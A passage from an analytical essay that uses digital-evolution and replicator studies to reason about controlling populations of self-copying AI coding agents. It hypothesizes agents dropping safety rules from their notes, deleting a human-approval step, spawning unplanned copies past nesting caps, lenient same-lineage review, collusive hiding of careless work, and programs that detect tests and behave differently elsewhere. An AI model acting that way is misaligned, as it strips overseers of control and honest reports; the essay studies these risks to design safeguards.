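Neither Hintze nor the Avida researchers tested safety instructions. But if instructions in inherited notes behave like the facts and the story, they would probably erode as agents rewrite their notes, or agents would trim them because shorter notes use fewer resources. The exceptions are instructions that the system copies exactly or that affect which notes it copies.

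Trimming can be much faster than erosion. In the opening example, 37 percent of files still had the line about customer data after 100 nights. Files without the line might also leave 2 percent more copies, because their agents have less to read and fewer reasons to stop and ask. In that case, only 14 percent of files would still have the line after 100 nights.

A good objection to this is that language models don't make changes at random. A model that summarizes its notes might recognize a safety rule as important and keep it, or add one where none existed. Bull and colleagues show that when mutation can recreate a lost type, that type never disappears completely. If 1 percent of files with the line lose it each night and 0.5 percent of those without it get it back, the share of files with the line settles at one third. The real rates would depend on the model and on how much it has to shorten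 the notes. A model could also drop a rule because it hasn't mattered lately.

Even a modest effect on copying could keep the line in most files. If files with the line leave 5 percent more copies and 1 percent of handovers lose it, the share of files with the line settles at about 79 percent. Similarly, Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015) found in *Context matters* that a modest preference for signals was enough to maintain mate signalling in Avida organisms, and outweighed drift in populations as small as about 340.

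The company could also tie the instruction to a trait that already gets agents copied. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) studied Avida organisms whose code for a complex logic function, EQU, included all the code for a simpler one, OR. When the researchers rewarded only OR, all 100 populations lost EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, at most 3 populations in 100 lost OR, because most mutations that destroyed OR also destroyed EQU. A deployment script that can't run without a person's approval might protect the approval step in the same way.

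Tying a trait to a useful function protects it less when the trait itself is penalized. When EQU was rewarded and OR penalized, all 100 populations kept EQU and lost OR. Another simple function, AND, was harder to separate from EQU. Only 47 of 100 populations lost it under a penalty, and losing it often required two mutations at once. A language model that can read the script could remove the approval step in a single edit, so tying safety to usefulness probably protects it less from deliberate editing than from random mutation.

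### Exact copying as an intervention

Computers copy files exactly unless something goes wrong, so keeping copies identical takes little technical effort. Errors enter when an agent rewrites or summarizes its notes. The company could keep its safety rules in a file that agents can read but not edit, and have the software give every new agent the original.

If it did this with the whole notes file, no new variants would appear, and evolution would stop once only one variant was left, as in the tree of identical subagents. Until then, an existing bad variant can still take over, as the careless file B did, so someone has to check what the system is about to preserve.

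Freezing the notes file makes agents less adaptable. They can't record that a test suite has moved or that a workaround no longer works, and any mistake in the file stays there. The organisms that never mutated in Clune and colleagues' contests had the same limitation. They beat their rivals within 40 generations but couldn't improve after that.

Freezing only part of the inheritance limits adaptation less than freezing all of it. In Hintze's block-catching lineage, the one that learned its task, most copies reproduced everything outside the controller exactly, while the controller kept changing. The company could likewise lock the safety rules and leave the notes about its code editable.

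Selection would still act on the open part, and a note there can weaken a rule without changing the locked line. If the note "The staging database doesn't count as customer data" saves agents time, files that contain it may spread. Preserving a text also doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. When Hintze trained a model only on its genome, the model could recite all 100 fact lines but answered none of the questions, and it needed separate training to use the facts. An agent with the rule in its prompt is more likely to act on it than that tiny model was, but the company would have to watch what its agents do with customer data to find out whether they follow the rule.

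## Limiting exploitation through isolation, spatial structure and group selection

Locking the wording of a safety rule doesn't stop agents from living off one another's work. In Tierra, parasites spread because any program could run its neighbours' code. People running a population of programs can restrict such access by giving each program its own memory, letting programs interact only with those nearby, or making groups survive and reproduce together. Researchers have tried all three with digital organisms or simulated molecules. These experiments did not involve AI agents, so anything they suggest about agents is an inference.

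### Isolation in Avida

Each Avida organism runs on its own simulated computer. Fortuna and colleagues describe its genome as circular, so a processor that reaches the last instruction returns to the first. In Tierra, the processor could continue into the next program in memory. An Avida mutant that loses its copying routine cannot use another program's, so it leaves no offspring.

Experimenters who want parasites in Avida have to add them as a separate kind of program, which lives inside a host and uses part of the host's processor time. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, free-living organisms and parasites in Avida cannot evolve into each other.

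Isolated organisms still compete for space. As *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* explains, each offspring takes a neighbouring location and overwrites any organism there, so organisms that copy themselves faster displace the others. In the bug-fixing company, the careless notes file B would also spread even if its agents had no access to anyone else's files.

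### What hosts gained from parasites

Isolation may also remove a pressure that makes programs more capable. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 Avida populations that evolved with parasites to 50 without them. Every population started from a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest of nine logic functions. Hosts had to perform at least one function to obtain resources, but harder functions brought no more resources than easy ones.

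A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function. It then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. With the remaining 20 percent, the ancestral host would have needed about 315 of Avida's time units to reproduce instead of 63.

After 500,000 time units, 17 of the 50 populations with parasites had evolved EQU, the most complex function, while none of the populations without parasites had. Hosts could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites didn't perform. But the parasites often performed four or five functions each, including some that matched earlier hosts, so hosts got little protection from returning to an old function or alternating between two easy ones. They had to find new functions, which were usually harder.

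Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only one resistant host and then one parasite that could infect it in each of 50 rounds. This removed the variety of parasites, and the hosts ended up about as simple as those that had evolved alone. In other experiments, the researchers kept the variety but stopped the parasites from responding to the hosts.

| Parasites in the population | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
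|---|---|
| Evolving alongside the hosts | Highest |
| Evolving until halfway, then removed | Fell after the removal, but stayed above that of hosts that never had parasites |
| A fixed mix, taken from the halfway point of an earlier run | Between the highest and the lowest |
| A changing mix, replayed from an earlier run | Between the highest and the lowest |
| None | Lowest |

Whether the lost complexity matters depends on what the designer wants. EQU was useful to these hosts mainly as protection, and infected hosts lost most of their processor time. Zaman and colleagues cite an earlier Avida experiment in which 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU without parasites, because the researchers also rewarded the eight simpler functions. But designers can reward simpler abilities in this way only if they know which ones lead to the ability they want.

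### Separate credentials and memory for agents

The closest equivalent for agents would be to give each lineage its own login, budget and notes, and to stop it from running other lineages' scripts. This should prevent the free-riding described earlier, in which subagents use shared notes without spending the tenth of their time that writing notes takes.

Suppose shared notes make every subagent 30 percent faster. Subagents that write notes then fix 11.7 bugs in the time non-writers fix 13, so the non-writers' template spreads. If each lineage can read only its own notes, the non-writers have none and fix 10. One lineage's notes will probably be less useful than everyone's combined. If they make its subagents 15 percent faster, writers fix 10.35 bugs and their template spreads, though they fix about 12 percent fewer bugs than they would if everyone wrote and shared notes. If private notes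 speed up the work by less than 11 percent, writers fix fewer bugs than non-writers.

A company that isolates its agents could still expose them to adversaries in a separate test environment. The results with fixed and replayed parasites suggest that a standard set of attacks would provide only some of the benefit, and attackers that adapt to the agents would provide more.

### Why parasites exhaust their own neighbourhood

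Parasites can lose much of their advantage when programs interact only with their neighbours, even if the programs aren't completely isolated. Much of the evidence comes from simulations of early life, in which molecules copy one another. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, modelled replicases, which copy other molecules, and parasites, which replicases can copy but which copy nothing themselves.

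When the molecules mix freely, the population eventually dies out. Parasites that attach to replicases more readily get copied more often, so parasites become more harmful until too few replicases remain to copy anything. A milder parasite gains no advantage from leaving replicases free, because more harmful parasites can use them just as easily.

On a surface where molecules move slowly, offspring stay close to their parents. Harmful parasites use up the replicases around them and then die out locally. Nearby replicases expand into the empty space with parasites following behind, which produces travelling waves. Sometimes a few replicases escape the parasites and start a new wave. Waves with weak parasites produce more new waves because replicases escape from them more often. Selection among waves therefore counteracts the selection for stronger parasites within each wave. It doesn't eliminate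 parasites or make them harmless, because strong parasites can invade areas where the others are too weak.

Boerlijst and Hogeweg showed in 1991 that spatial patterns can protect a hypercycle, a ring of molecule types in which each type helps to copy the next. In a well-mixed hypercycle, a parasite that receives help but gives none can destroy the whole ring. On a grid, rings of five or more types form rotating spirals. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues explain in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (2017) that a parasite that appears in an established spiral gets pushed to the outer edge, where it decays. A parasite placed exactly at the centre can kill the spiral, but neighbouring spirals then take over the space.

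Hogeweg (2025) notes in *Prebiotic evolution* that all of a spiral's long-term descendants come from its core. Faster-rotating spirals also displace slower ones. Selection can then favour traits that are bad for the individual molecule, such as early death. *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions* (1995) describes this as selection shifting to the level of the spirals.

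However, the spirals are fragile. According to *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, they don't form if the molecule types differ too much, and they break down when mutations keep changing the molecules' properties. Irregular waves tolerate such differences better. Mutants can also shorten the ring by helping a type further along it, and the shorter ring may no longer form protective spirals. Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that hypercycles cannot explain how early life stored enough information, with or without spatial structure. The more general finding that local interaction can prevent extinction doesn't depend on hypercycles, and it also held in Stringmol.

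### Parasites that improved the replicators

Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, found a benefit from parasites similar to the one in Avida. They let replicators evolve the rate at which they attached to other molecules to copy them. Without parasites, this rate fell to about 0.05, barely above the death rate of 0.03. A replicator that spends less time copying others is more often available for others to copy, so the replicators were free-riding on one another. The population survived only because neighbours recolonized areas where the rate had fallen too low and the replicators had died out, and it went extinct when the researchers mixed the molecules.

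When Colizzi and Hogeweg added parasites that replicators attached to at least 1.7 times as readily as they did to one another, the copying rate instead evolved towards its maximum, and replicators greatly outnumbered parasites. These parasites left large empty areas behind them, which the fastest-copying replicators colonized first. Weaker parasites raised the rate only a little. At intermediate strengths, with a ratio between 1.5 and 1.6, the outcome depended on the starting conditions, so adding parasites is not a reliable way to improve a population.

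### Limited communication between agents

The bug-fixing company could create spatial structure by letting agents exchange notes only with agents that work on related code. If a free-riding template took over one area, the notes there would get worse and its agents would fix fewer bugs. Templates from neighbouring areas could then replace it.

This depends on the damage staying local. If all agents draw on one shared budget, a free-rider harms distant agents as much as its neighbours. The company would also have to refill a failed area with templates from more successful areas. If it always reinstalled the template that had failed there, the failure would have no effect on which templates spread.

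Limiting communication would also slow the spread of useful notes. Suppose 10,000 agents form a square grid and each passes a new note to its eight neighbours every round. A note that starts in the middle needs about 50 rounds to reach everyone. If agents could contact anyone and the number with the note doubled every round, it would take 14 rounds. The grid slows a harmful note by the same amount, so limited communication helps most when the company can use the extra time to find and remove it.

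### The stochastic corrector

Waves and spirals form by themselves, and a spiral has no offspring. In the stochastic corrector model, which Szathmáry and Demeter published in 1987, groups do reproduce. The groups are vesicles, small enclosed droplets that contain several types of molecule. Szilágyi and colleagues describe a version with two types, both of which the vesicle needs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their amounts, then

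$$\dot x_1 = a x_1 (x_1x_2)^{1/4} - d x_1 - \frac{x_1(x_1+x_2)}{K},$$

$$\dot x_2 = b x_2 (x_1x_2)^{1/4} - d x_2 - \frac{x_2(x_1+x_2)}{K}.$$

Here $d$ is the rate of decay, $K$ limits how many molecules fit in the vesicle, and $a$ is larger than $b$, so type 1 copies faster. The factor $(x_1x_2)^{1/4}$ is zero if either type is missing, because neither can replicate without the other. The decay and crowding terms affect both types equally, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two:

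$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2} = (a-b)(x_1x_2)^{1/4}.$$

This is positive as long as both types are present, so type 1 always gains on type 2. If nothing intervened, type 2 would become so rare that neither type could replicate fast enough, and both would die out.

But a vesicle splits in two when it has grown large enough, and its molecules go to one half or the other at random, so some of the new vesicles have a better mix than their parent. These grow and split sooner, so they leave more offspring. The faster molecules still become more common inside every vesicle, but the population keeps producing vesicles with a good mix.

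Random splitting is much more likely to produce a group without cheaters when groups are small. Suppose a group of eight with two cheaters splits into two groups of four. The chance that both cheaters end up in the same half, leaving the other half free of cheaters, is 43 percent. If a group of 80 with 20 cheaters splits into two groups of 40, the chance that one half has no cheaters is less than one in ten million.

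Small groups also lose members they need when they split. If a group of eight contains two each of four essential types, only 23 percent of random splits give both halves all four. Takeuchi and Hogeweg found that their vesicles could not survive below a certain size, most likely for this reason. Above that size, larger vesicles made the population less stable. Chance produced smaller differences between them, so selection among vesicles had less variation to act on, and harmful mutants appeared in them more often.

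In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulations, parasites grew more harmful over each vesicle's lifetime, and the vesicles that survived in the long run descended from those whose parasites were still mild. In an earlier model of theirs, parasites rarely killed the vesicles, and selection among vesicles worked well only when the researchers set a high enough death rate. For selection among groups to limit exploitation, heavily exploited groups therefore have to die out, not just do slightly worse than others.

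*Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* tested the stochastic corrector against parasites that contributed nothing to the group. The parasites made up 25 percent of genes at the start and copied themselves 50 percent faster than useful genes. Their share began to fall in the second generation, and they had almost vanished after about 16 generations. There is also some laboratory evidence. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* credits Matsumura and colleagues with the first experimental illustration, a 2016 study that used temporary compartments.

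### When selection between groups wins

Suppose the bug-fixing company has two teams of ten. Nine members of one team write notes, but just one of the other does. If $x$ is the share of writers in a team, each free-rider leaves $1+0.5x$ copies, because everyone in the team benefits from its notes. Each writer leaves 0.1 fewer, because writing takes time.

| Team | Copies per writer | Copies per free-rider | Writers before | Writers after |
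|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly writers | 1.35 | 1.45 | 90% | 89% |
| Mostly free-riders | 0.95 | 1.05 | 10% | 9% |
| Both teams together | 1.31 | 1.09 | 50% | 55% |

The share of writers falls within each team but rises overall, because the team with more writers leaves 13.6 copies and the other leaves 10.4. If each team had started with five writers, the overall share of writers would have fallen to 48 percent.

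The Price equation gives the general condition. Let $b$ be the benefit from a team made up entirely of writers and $c$ the cost of writing, so here $b=0.5$ and $c=0.1$. If copying is exact, the share of writers rises when

$$bF > c.$$

$F$ is the fraction of the variation that lies between teams. It is 0 if all teams have the same share of writers and 1 if every team is all writers or all free-riders. In the table $F$ is 0.64, and writers need it to be more than 0.2.

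If the company assembles teams of $n$ agents at random, $F$ averages $1/n$, so writers gain only in teams of fewer than five. Even then, they gain because their own share of the benefit, $b/n$, is greater than the cost. For writing to spread when it is a net loss to the writer, teams have to differ more than random assembly would make them. Szilágyi and colleagues describe the same condition in David Sloan Wilson's trait-group model, in which groups repeatedly form, compete and mix again.

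Teams can stay different if their members' copies remain with them, but moving agents between teams makes the teams more alike. Suppose 10 percent of each team's members swap places with random members of other teams every round, and nothing renews the differences. $F$ would fall from 0.64 to 0.2 in about eight rounds, at which point writers would have no advantage left.

### Keeping or discarding whole teams

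When an orchestrator assembles a new team for every job and copies the templates with the best individual records, free-riders have an advantage. The company could instead judge each team on its joint result, then copy or discard all its templates and notes together. This is easier with software than with vesicles, because the company can copy a team exactly, with the same proportion of writers. Free-riders then gain nothing over their teammates, unless members can also make extra copies of themselves within the team.

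Such a policy has several drawbacks. When the company discards a bad team, it also loses the good members' notes. It has fewer results to compare, since 1,000 agents in teams of five produce only 200, so luck has more influence on which templates spread. If the company copies useful notes from one team to another, it may also copy free-riding instructions.

If the company checks only whether bug fixes pass the tests, a team whose members help each other hide careless work could also spread faster than an honest team.

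### Altruism towards kin

Organisms can also help relatives without belonging to a fixed group. The usual condition for selection to favour this is Hamilton's rule, which has the same form as the rule for teams, with genetic relatedness in place of $F$. Suppose an organism that would have made one copy of itself dies instead, and its death gives each of eight neighbours an extra 0.2 copies. The total benefit is 1.6 copies, so selection favours the sacrifice if the organism's relatedness to its neighbours is above $1/1.6$, or about 0.63.

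In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) tested whether such self-sacrifice could evolve in Avida. They ran 30 populations under each set of conditions for about 2,000 generations. In some conditions, an organism that destroyed itself provided resources to nearby relatives. In others, it injured non-relatives, which left more resources for its relatives. Self-destruction evolved without needing any advantage other than these benefits to relatives to get started. Giving resources to relatives was the more beneficial form, but it worked over a narrower range of rules for which organisms counted as relatives.

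These rules matter because if the definition of a relative is too broad, organisms that never sacrifice themselves can benefit from those that do. If it is too narrow, it excludes mutants that still carry the self-sacrifice gene or have some other useful trait, and those mutants fail to spread.

Agents that helped others from the same lineage would face a similar problem. If they recognized relatives by template name, a free-riding variant could keep the name and delete the instruction to help. If they required identical text, they would fail to recognize an improved version of their own template.

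The company might not want its agents to favour relatives at all. Suppose some subagents review others' bug fixes, and the company copies the templates whose fixes pass review. A template that makes reviewers more lenient towards their own lineage would spread, even if its fixes were worse. The company could prevent this by assigning reviewers from a different lineage, if it records which agents descend from which.

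## Limiting exploitation by controlling who may reproduce

A record of which agents descend from which would also let the company limit how many descendants an agent may have, or stop it from having any. Such rules limit how far an exploitative agent can spread, though they don't prevent it from exploiting others.

### Caps on descent

Suppose no agent may create more than $b$ subagents, and the family tree may extend no more than $d$ levels below the root. The tree then holds at most

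$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

agents. With ten subagents per agent and three levels, the limit is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111. Allowing only five subagents per agent would lower it to 156, and removing one level would lower it to 111.

Knierim and colleagues tested a related cap, on the ancestry of pieces of code, in the soups of random strings where self-copying programs arise without a designer. In their terms, a merger happens when a program copies two or more neighbouring bytes that no program has copied together before. A merger can join pieces from earlier mergers, so the mergers form a tree. Depth is a merger's level in this tree, and width is the number of different parents that the resulting string has in it. If an interaction led to a merger beyond the limit, the system cancelled the interaction and restored both programs.

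The researchers tested a claim that such caps stop self-replicators from emerging. Replicators still emerged, only somewhat later, when the limit on depth or width was as low as 2. The strictest limits ruled out copying, so programs could change bytes only by raising or lowering their values. Even then, 40 percent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million rounds.

But the caps did stop replicators from taking over. This is unsurprising where the limit forbids all copying. At looser limits, a replicator can repeat a copy it has already made, since that isn't a merger. Once one of its bytes changes, however, its next copy joins bytes that no program has copied together before, which creates a merger one level deeper. A lineage that keeps changing would eventually reach the cap, which is probably what held the replicators back.

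A limit on nesting could have a similar effect on agents. A template that makes agents create needless copies of themselves could still arise, but its tree would end at the third level. The experiment is weaker evidence for limiting the number of subagents per parent, because width in the soup is the number of sources a string came from, not the number of offspring it leaves.

Both limits also apply to one tree at a time. If the company copies notes from one night's tree to the next night's root, the count of levels restarts but the notes remain, so the careless file B could still spread from night to night. DISHTINY, a system in which digital cells can form multicellular groups, deliberately resets a similar count. *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2021) describes a counter that starts at zero when a cell founds a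 new group. Each cell that joins the group's body starts one step above its parent, and the counters also rise with time. A cell can no longer add cells to the body once its counter reaches 3 in the smaller kind of group or 9 in the larger. This limits the life of each group, but the lineage continues through the groups it founds.

Human cells also have a cap on how many times they can divide. Fetal cells typically stop after 40 to 60 divisions, because telomeres, the protective ends of their chromosomes, get shorter each time. *Quantifying replicative senescence as a tumor suppressor pathway* (Rodriguez-Brenes, Wodarz and Komarova, 2015) models how well this cap contains an abnormal growth that starts from one cell. If no cells died, 60 rounds of division would produce more than a billion billion descendants, so the cap helps only because cells also die. With a cap of 60 divisions, the expected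 population stays below a billion cells, a size at which solid tumours are commonly detected, unless cells divide at least 2.6 times as often as they die.

The cap fails when a mutation activates telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. Rodriguez-Brenes and colleagues found that this has probably happened by the time a tumour is large enough to detect, even if the original cell had no active telomerase.

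The bug-fixing company would face the same problem if it stored an agent's level in the agent's own prompt, as in "You are at level 3 and may not create subagents". Suppose one handover in 100,000 loses this line. The chance of at least one loss in a full tree of 1,111 agents is about 1.1 percent, and over 100 nights it is about 67 percent. An agent without the line can keep multiplying while all the others have to stop, so the cap gives it an advantage. The company can avoid this by keeping the count in the software that starts new agents, where no agent can edit it. Even a secure cap, however, would stop a job that really needs a fourth level.

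### When new lines keep arising

The caps in the soups stopped takeovers, but new replicators still appeared. A steady supply of new lines can maintain a population even if each line dies out.

Suppose some agents start copies of themselves that nobody planned, and the company catches enough of them that each unplanned copy leaves 0.8 successors on average. Every line of unplanned copies then dies out eventually. But if five new ones arise in each generation, there will usually be some running. Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration, where "immigration" means arrivals from outside the existing lines. If $X_n$ is the number of unplanned copies in generation $n$, then

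$$X_{n+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{X_n} \xi_i + Y_{n+1},$$

where $\xi_i$ is the number of successors that copy $i$ leaves and $Y_{n+1}$ is the number of new arrivals. Let $m$ be the average number of successors and $y$ the average number of arrivals. The expected number in the next generation is $m$ times the current number plus $y$. When $m$ is below 1, it settles at

$$\frac{y}{1-m},$$

as *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) states. Here that is 5/0.2 = 25. If there are none at the start, the expected number is 5 after one generation, 9 after two and about 22 after ten.

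The result is very sensitive to $m$ when $m$ is close to 1. With 0.95 successors per copy the number settles at 100, and with 0.4 it settles at about 8. It is also proportional to the supply, so ten new copies per generation would give 50 instead of 25. If the company's whole fleet grew by 5 percent per generation and the supply grew with it, the number of unplanned copies would eventually grow at the same rate, doubling about every 14 generations, even though each individual line would die out.

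Epidemiologists call such lines stuttering chains. The examples in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* include Nipah virus, which people catch from animals, and drug-resistant infections in some hospitals. Reducing transmission between people makes each chain shorter but doesn't affect how often a new one starts.

A long series of failed lines also gives evolution many chances to produce one that spreads. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) models an animal infection that at first cannot spread between people. After one or two adaptations, each case infects 0.1 others on average, and after three it infects 2. In one simulation, the infection entered the human population 6,173 times before a line spread widely. Only 0.16 percent of the outbreaks had more than two cases, so there was almost no warning. When the second adaptation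 instead raised the average to 0.9, larger outbreaks usually occurred before a line spread widely.

The fact that earlier lines died out is therefore limited evidence of safety. If one new line in 145 would take off, there would still be an even chance that the first 100 lines all died out. At five new lines per generation, there would also be an even chance that at least one takes off in the next 20 generations.

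The company could at least compare each new line of agents with earlier ones. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an alarm that goes off when an outbreak is unusually large. When adaptation was gradual, the alarm took 5.8 cases on average to detect an infection that was about to spread widely. An alarm that also tracked new cases per day took 4.2, but it gave about one false alarm per real emergence, compared with 0.7 for the first alarm. The company could similarly log the size and growth of every unplanned line, as well as what started it, since removing a common cause would mean fewer unplanned lines.

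### Reproduction tied to the task

The company could also let templates multiply only in return for useful work. Avida similarly gives organisms more processor time for performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), performing NOT or NAND doubled an organism's speed, while performing EQU, the hardest of nine functions, multiplied it by 32. The factor is $2^n$, where $n$ is the smallest number of NAND operations the function requires. The factors for different functions multiply, so an organism that performs all nine runs $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. Each function counts only once in an organism's life, so repeating an easy one earns nothing more.

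Rewarding only the hardest task may not work. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, compared with the 23 of 50 mentioned earlier, because selection no longer preserved the simpler functions that EQU builds on. Rewards can also lead organisms to exchange one ability for another. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one other function, but the organism still gained overall because the reward for EQU was larger.

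Cicala and colleagues linked replication to problem-solving more loosely, in the soup where the first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. Programs can copy themselves only during interactions. The system tests whether each program can calculate a polynomial, such as $x^2+3x$, for three random inputs. A program that gets all three right and works quickly is almost certain to be selected for an interaction, while one that fails is selected 30 percent of the time.

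Solving the task gives a program up to about 3.3 times as many chances to reproduce, but a solver that can't copy itself still has no offspring. A program that ignores the task can outcompete a solver if it copies itself more than about 3.3 times as reliably.

The soup also had 32 different polynomials, each assigned to its own group of programs. The groups occasionally interacted, so solutions to easy tasks could spread to groups with harder ones. When each polynomial instead had a separate population, 32 times as large as a group, these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. In another comparison, the system itself copied the selected programs exactly, so they didn't need copying code. Programs solved more of the hard tasks this way than when they had to evolve their own replication. This gives companies that want useful work from their agents a reason to keep copying in their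 own software, where it is also easier to control.

A program that passes the test may behave differently elsewhere. Programs in this soup were less likely to interact if they ran for a long time during the test. In a minority of runs, they evolved to stop early during the test but not during interactions. They told the two apart using a number that was always zero in interactions but nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible test inputs. The difference was harmless because, unlike Ofria's halting organisms, these programs still did what the test was meant to check. But a program could use the same cue to do something else outside the test.

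A program can do its task and still harm others. The parasites studied by Zaman and colleagues also performed logic functions, and used them to infect hosts. Similarly, an agent could fix enough bugs to earn more copies and still use up other agents' budgets.

### Workers that leave no offspring

Only an animal's germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, can found a new animal. The other cells, called somatic cells, do the body's work. *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* (Chase, 2014) explains that this division separates a cell's fitness from the organism's.

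Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, observed a division between reproductive and non-reproductive cells evolve in a system based on Avida. Their world held 400 multicellular organisms of up to 25 cells each. The cells earned resources by performing logic functions, and an organism with 500 units of resources could reproduce. The system then chose one eligible cell at random to found a new organism, which replaced an existing one. Every cell was eligible at first, but executing a certain instruction made a cell, and all the cells it later produced, ineligible.

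Eight of the nine functions were "dirty work", because performing them could damage the cell's genome. At an intermediate level of damage, about 72 percent of cells evolved to be ineligible, and they did 99 percent of the dirty work. On average, an ineligible cell performed 64 damaging functions, and an eligible cell performed less than one. The eligible cells passed on a nearly undamaged genome, including the instructions for the work they didn't do.

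The division evolved in two steps. First, some cells that were eligible to reproduce did much more of the dirty work than others. Later, these cells became ineligible, so their damage no longer reached the next generation. When the work caused little damage, the division brought too little benefit to evolve. When it caused very high damage, cells that did any of it were ruined, so selection removed the work itself. The division also failed to evolve when cells could receive unlimited rewards for the harmless function NOT. Unlimited rewards for an easy task can therefore keep harder work from evolving. Avida usually avoids this by rewarding each function only once.

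Having workers allowed populations to take on more damaging work. In an experiment where some functions did more damage than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved workers, and 24 of these 27 performed the most damaging function. Only 3 of 30 populations performed that function when the researchers prevented cells from becoming ineligible. Organisms with workers also aged faster. Late in life, they gathered resources at 18 percent of the rate they had when young, compared with 40 percent for organisms that couldn't evolve workers.

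### Why cheating doesn't pay for a worker, and when it does

In the Price equation, a trait spreads through the copies its carriers leave. A worker cell leaves no copies in the next generation of organisms, whatever it does. A mutation that makes a worker cell take more resources or do less work is lost when the body dies. The worker cell's genes persist only through the cells eligible to reproduce that share them, so selection favours work that helps the whole organism reproduce.

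A mutant cell can still gain by not becoming a worker. In evolved populations, Goldsby and colleagues altered some cells by removing the instruction that makes a cell ineligible to found new organisms. These defectors became more common at first, since they now had a chance of founding organisms, but eventually died out. They had been doing dirty work, so they passed on damaged genomes. Defectors were also at a disadvantage because every organism starts from a single cell, so an organism founded by a defector inherits the defect throughout and has no cooperative cells to make up for it.

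Biologists disagree about how much protection a shared genome gives against exploitation. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* describes the view that it is enough for cells to be nearly identical genetically and to benefit from dividing labour. Others argue that organisms also need safeguards, such as setting germ cells apart early in life or having cells police one another.

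In DISHTINY, cells can evolve restraint without a fixed body or a rule that bars them from reproducing. The cells share one grid, and a cell reproduces by replacing a neighbour. It can keep the offspring in its own group or have it found a new one. In all four sets of conditions Moreno and Ofria tried, the cells that came to dominate reproduced less inside a group than at its edge, where they were more likely to replace a competitor than a relative. Some cells even destroyed themselves, which accounted for 2 percent of deaths in one population and 15 percent in another. Versions without self-destruction lost to the originals in 18 of 20 contests for one population and 20 of 20 for the other. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) describes a later version in which a cell with enough resources can also block a neighbour's attempt to replace it.

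The separation breaks down in cancer. Although somatic cells can't found a new animal, many can still divide, and a mutant that divides faster can spread within the body. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation: limiting cell division, dying when appropriate, doing specialized work, sharing resources and maintaining the environment around the cells. Selection among an animal's cells favours the cheaters for as long as the animal lives, even though selection among animals favours ways to suppress them.

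To apply this separation, the bug-fixing company could start every agent from master files that only its staff can change. Agents would receive copies, and nothing they wrote would be saved to the masters. Selection among agents could then occur only within a single run. Suppose one agent in 1,000 carries a variant that leaves 30 percent more copies per level. The variant would grow to only about 0.2 percent of the population over three levels, but to nearly half over 26. A cap on nesting therefore also protects the separation between workers and masters.

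The separation is even stricter in Thearling and Ray's parallel version of Tierra. An organism's extra processors all run one shared copy of its program and shut down before the organism divides, so no processor has a genome of its own that could change and spread. Parasites still appeared, because one organism could exploit another. Selection among master files would also continue if the company copied whichever file's workers fixed the most bugs. A master file that made all its workers careless could spread this way, even though no individual worker could.

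The main drawback, as with frozen notes, is that nothing the workers learn reaches later agents. If another agent summarizes the workers' notes and adds the best lines to the master files, the company keeps what they learned, but this also lets the workers' text reproduce. A person or an independent check would then have to decide which lines to admit.

### Comparing the interventions

The table includes the measures from earlier sections. Most of the evidence comes from digital organisms, simulated molecules or mathematical models, so the drawbacks and failures for AI agents are partly inferred.

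| Measure | What it acts on | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing lineages that speed up | Growth of each lineage | Worked in Ofria's account of his Avida experiment | Also removes lineages that are faster because they are better | Misses harmful traits that don't affect growth |
| Exact copying | New variation | Hintze's populations stopped evolving when mutation stopped | No adaptation | Preserves existing faults |
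| Isolation | Access to other programs | Parasites appear in Avida only if researchers add them | Less sharing, and simpler functions in the hosts of Zaman and colleagues | Faster copiers still displace others |
| Local interaction | Which programs meet | Takeuchi and Hogeweg's molecules survived on a surface but not when mixed | Useful notes spread slowly | Shared budgets carry the damage everywhere |
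| Group selection | Which teams continue | Groups performed 4.5 of 5 tasks with it and 0.8 without it in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* | Good members go when their team does | Placing 5 percent of offspring in other groups cut the result to 3.0 tasks |
| Caps on descent | Depth and size of a tree | Replicators arose but didn't take over in the soups of Knierim and colleagues | Blocks some large jobs | The count restarts, or an agent edits it |
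| Reducing the supply of new lines | How often unplanned lines start | Branching models | Someone has to find the causes | One of the remaining lines adapts and takes off |
| Tying reproduction to the task | Which variants get more copies | EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations of Lenski and colleagues | Needs a measurable task and easier steps towards it | Programs pass the test but behave differently elsewhere |
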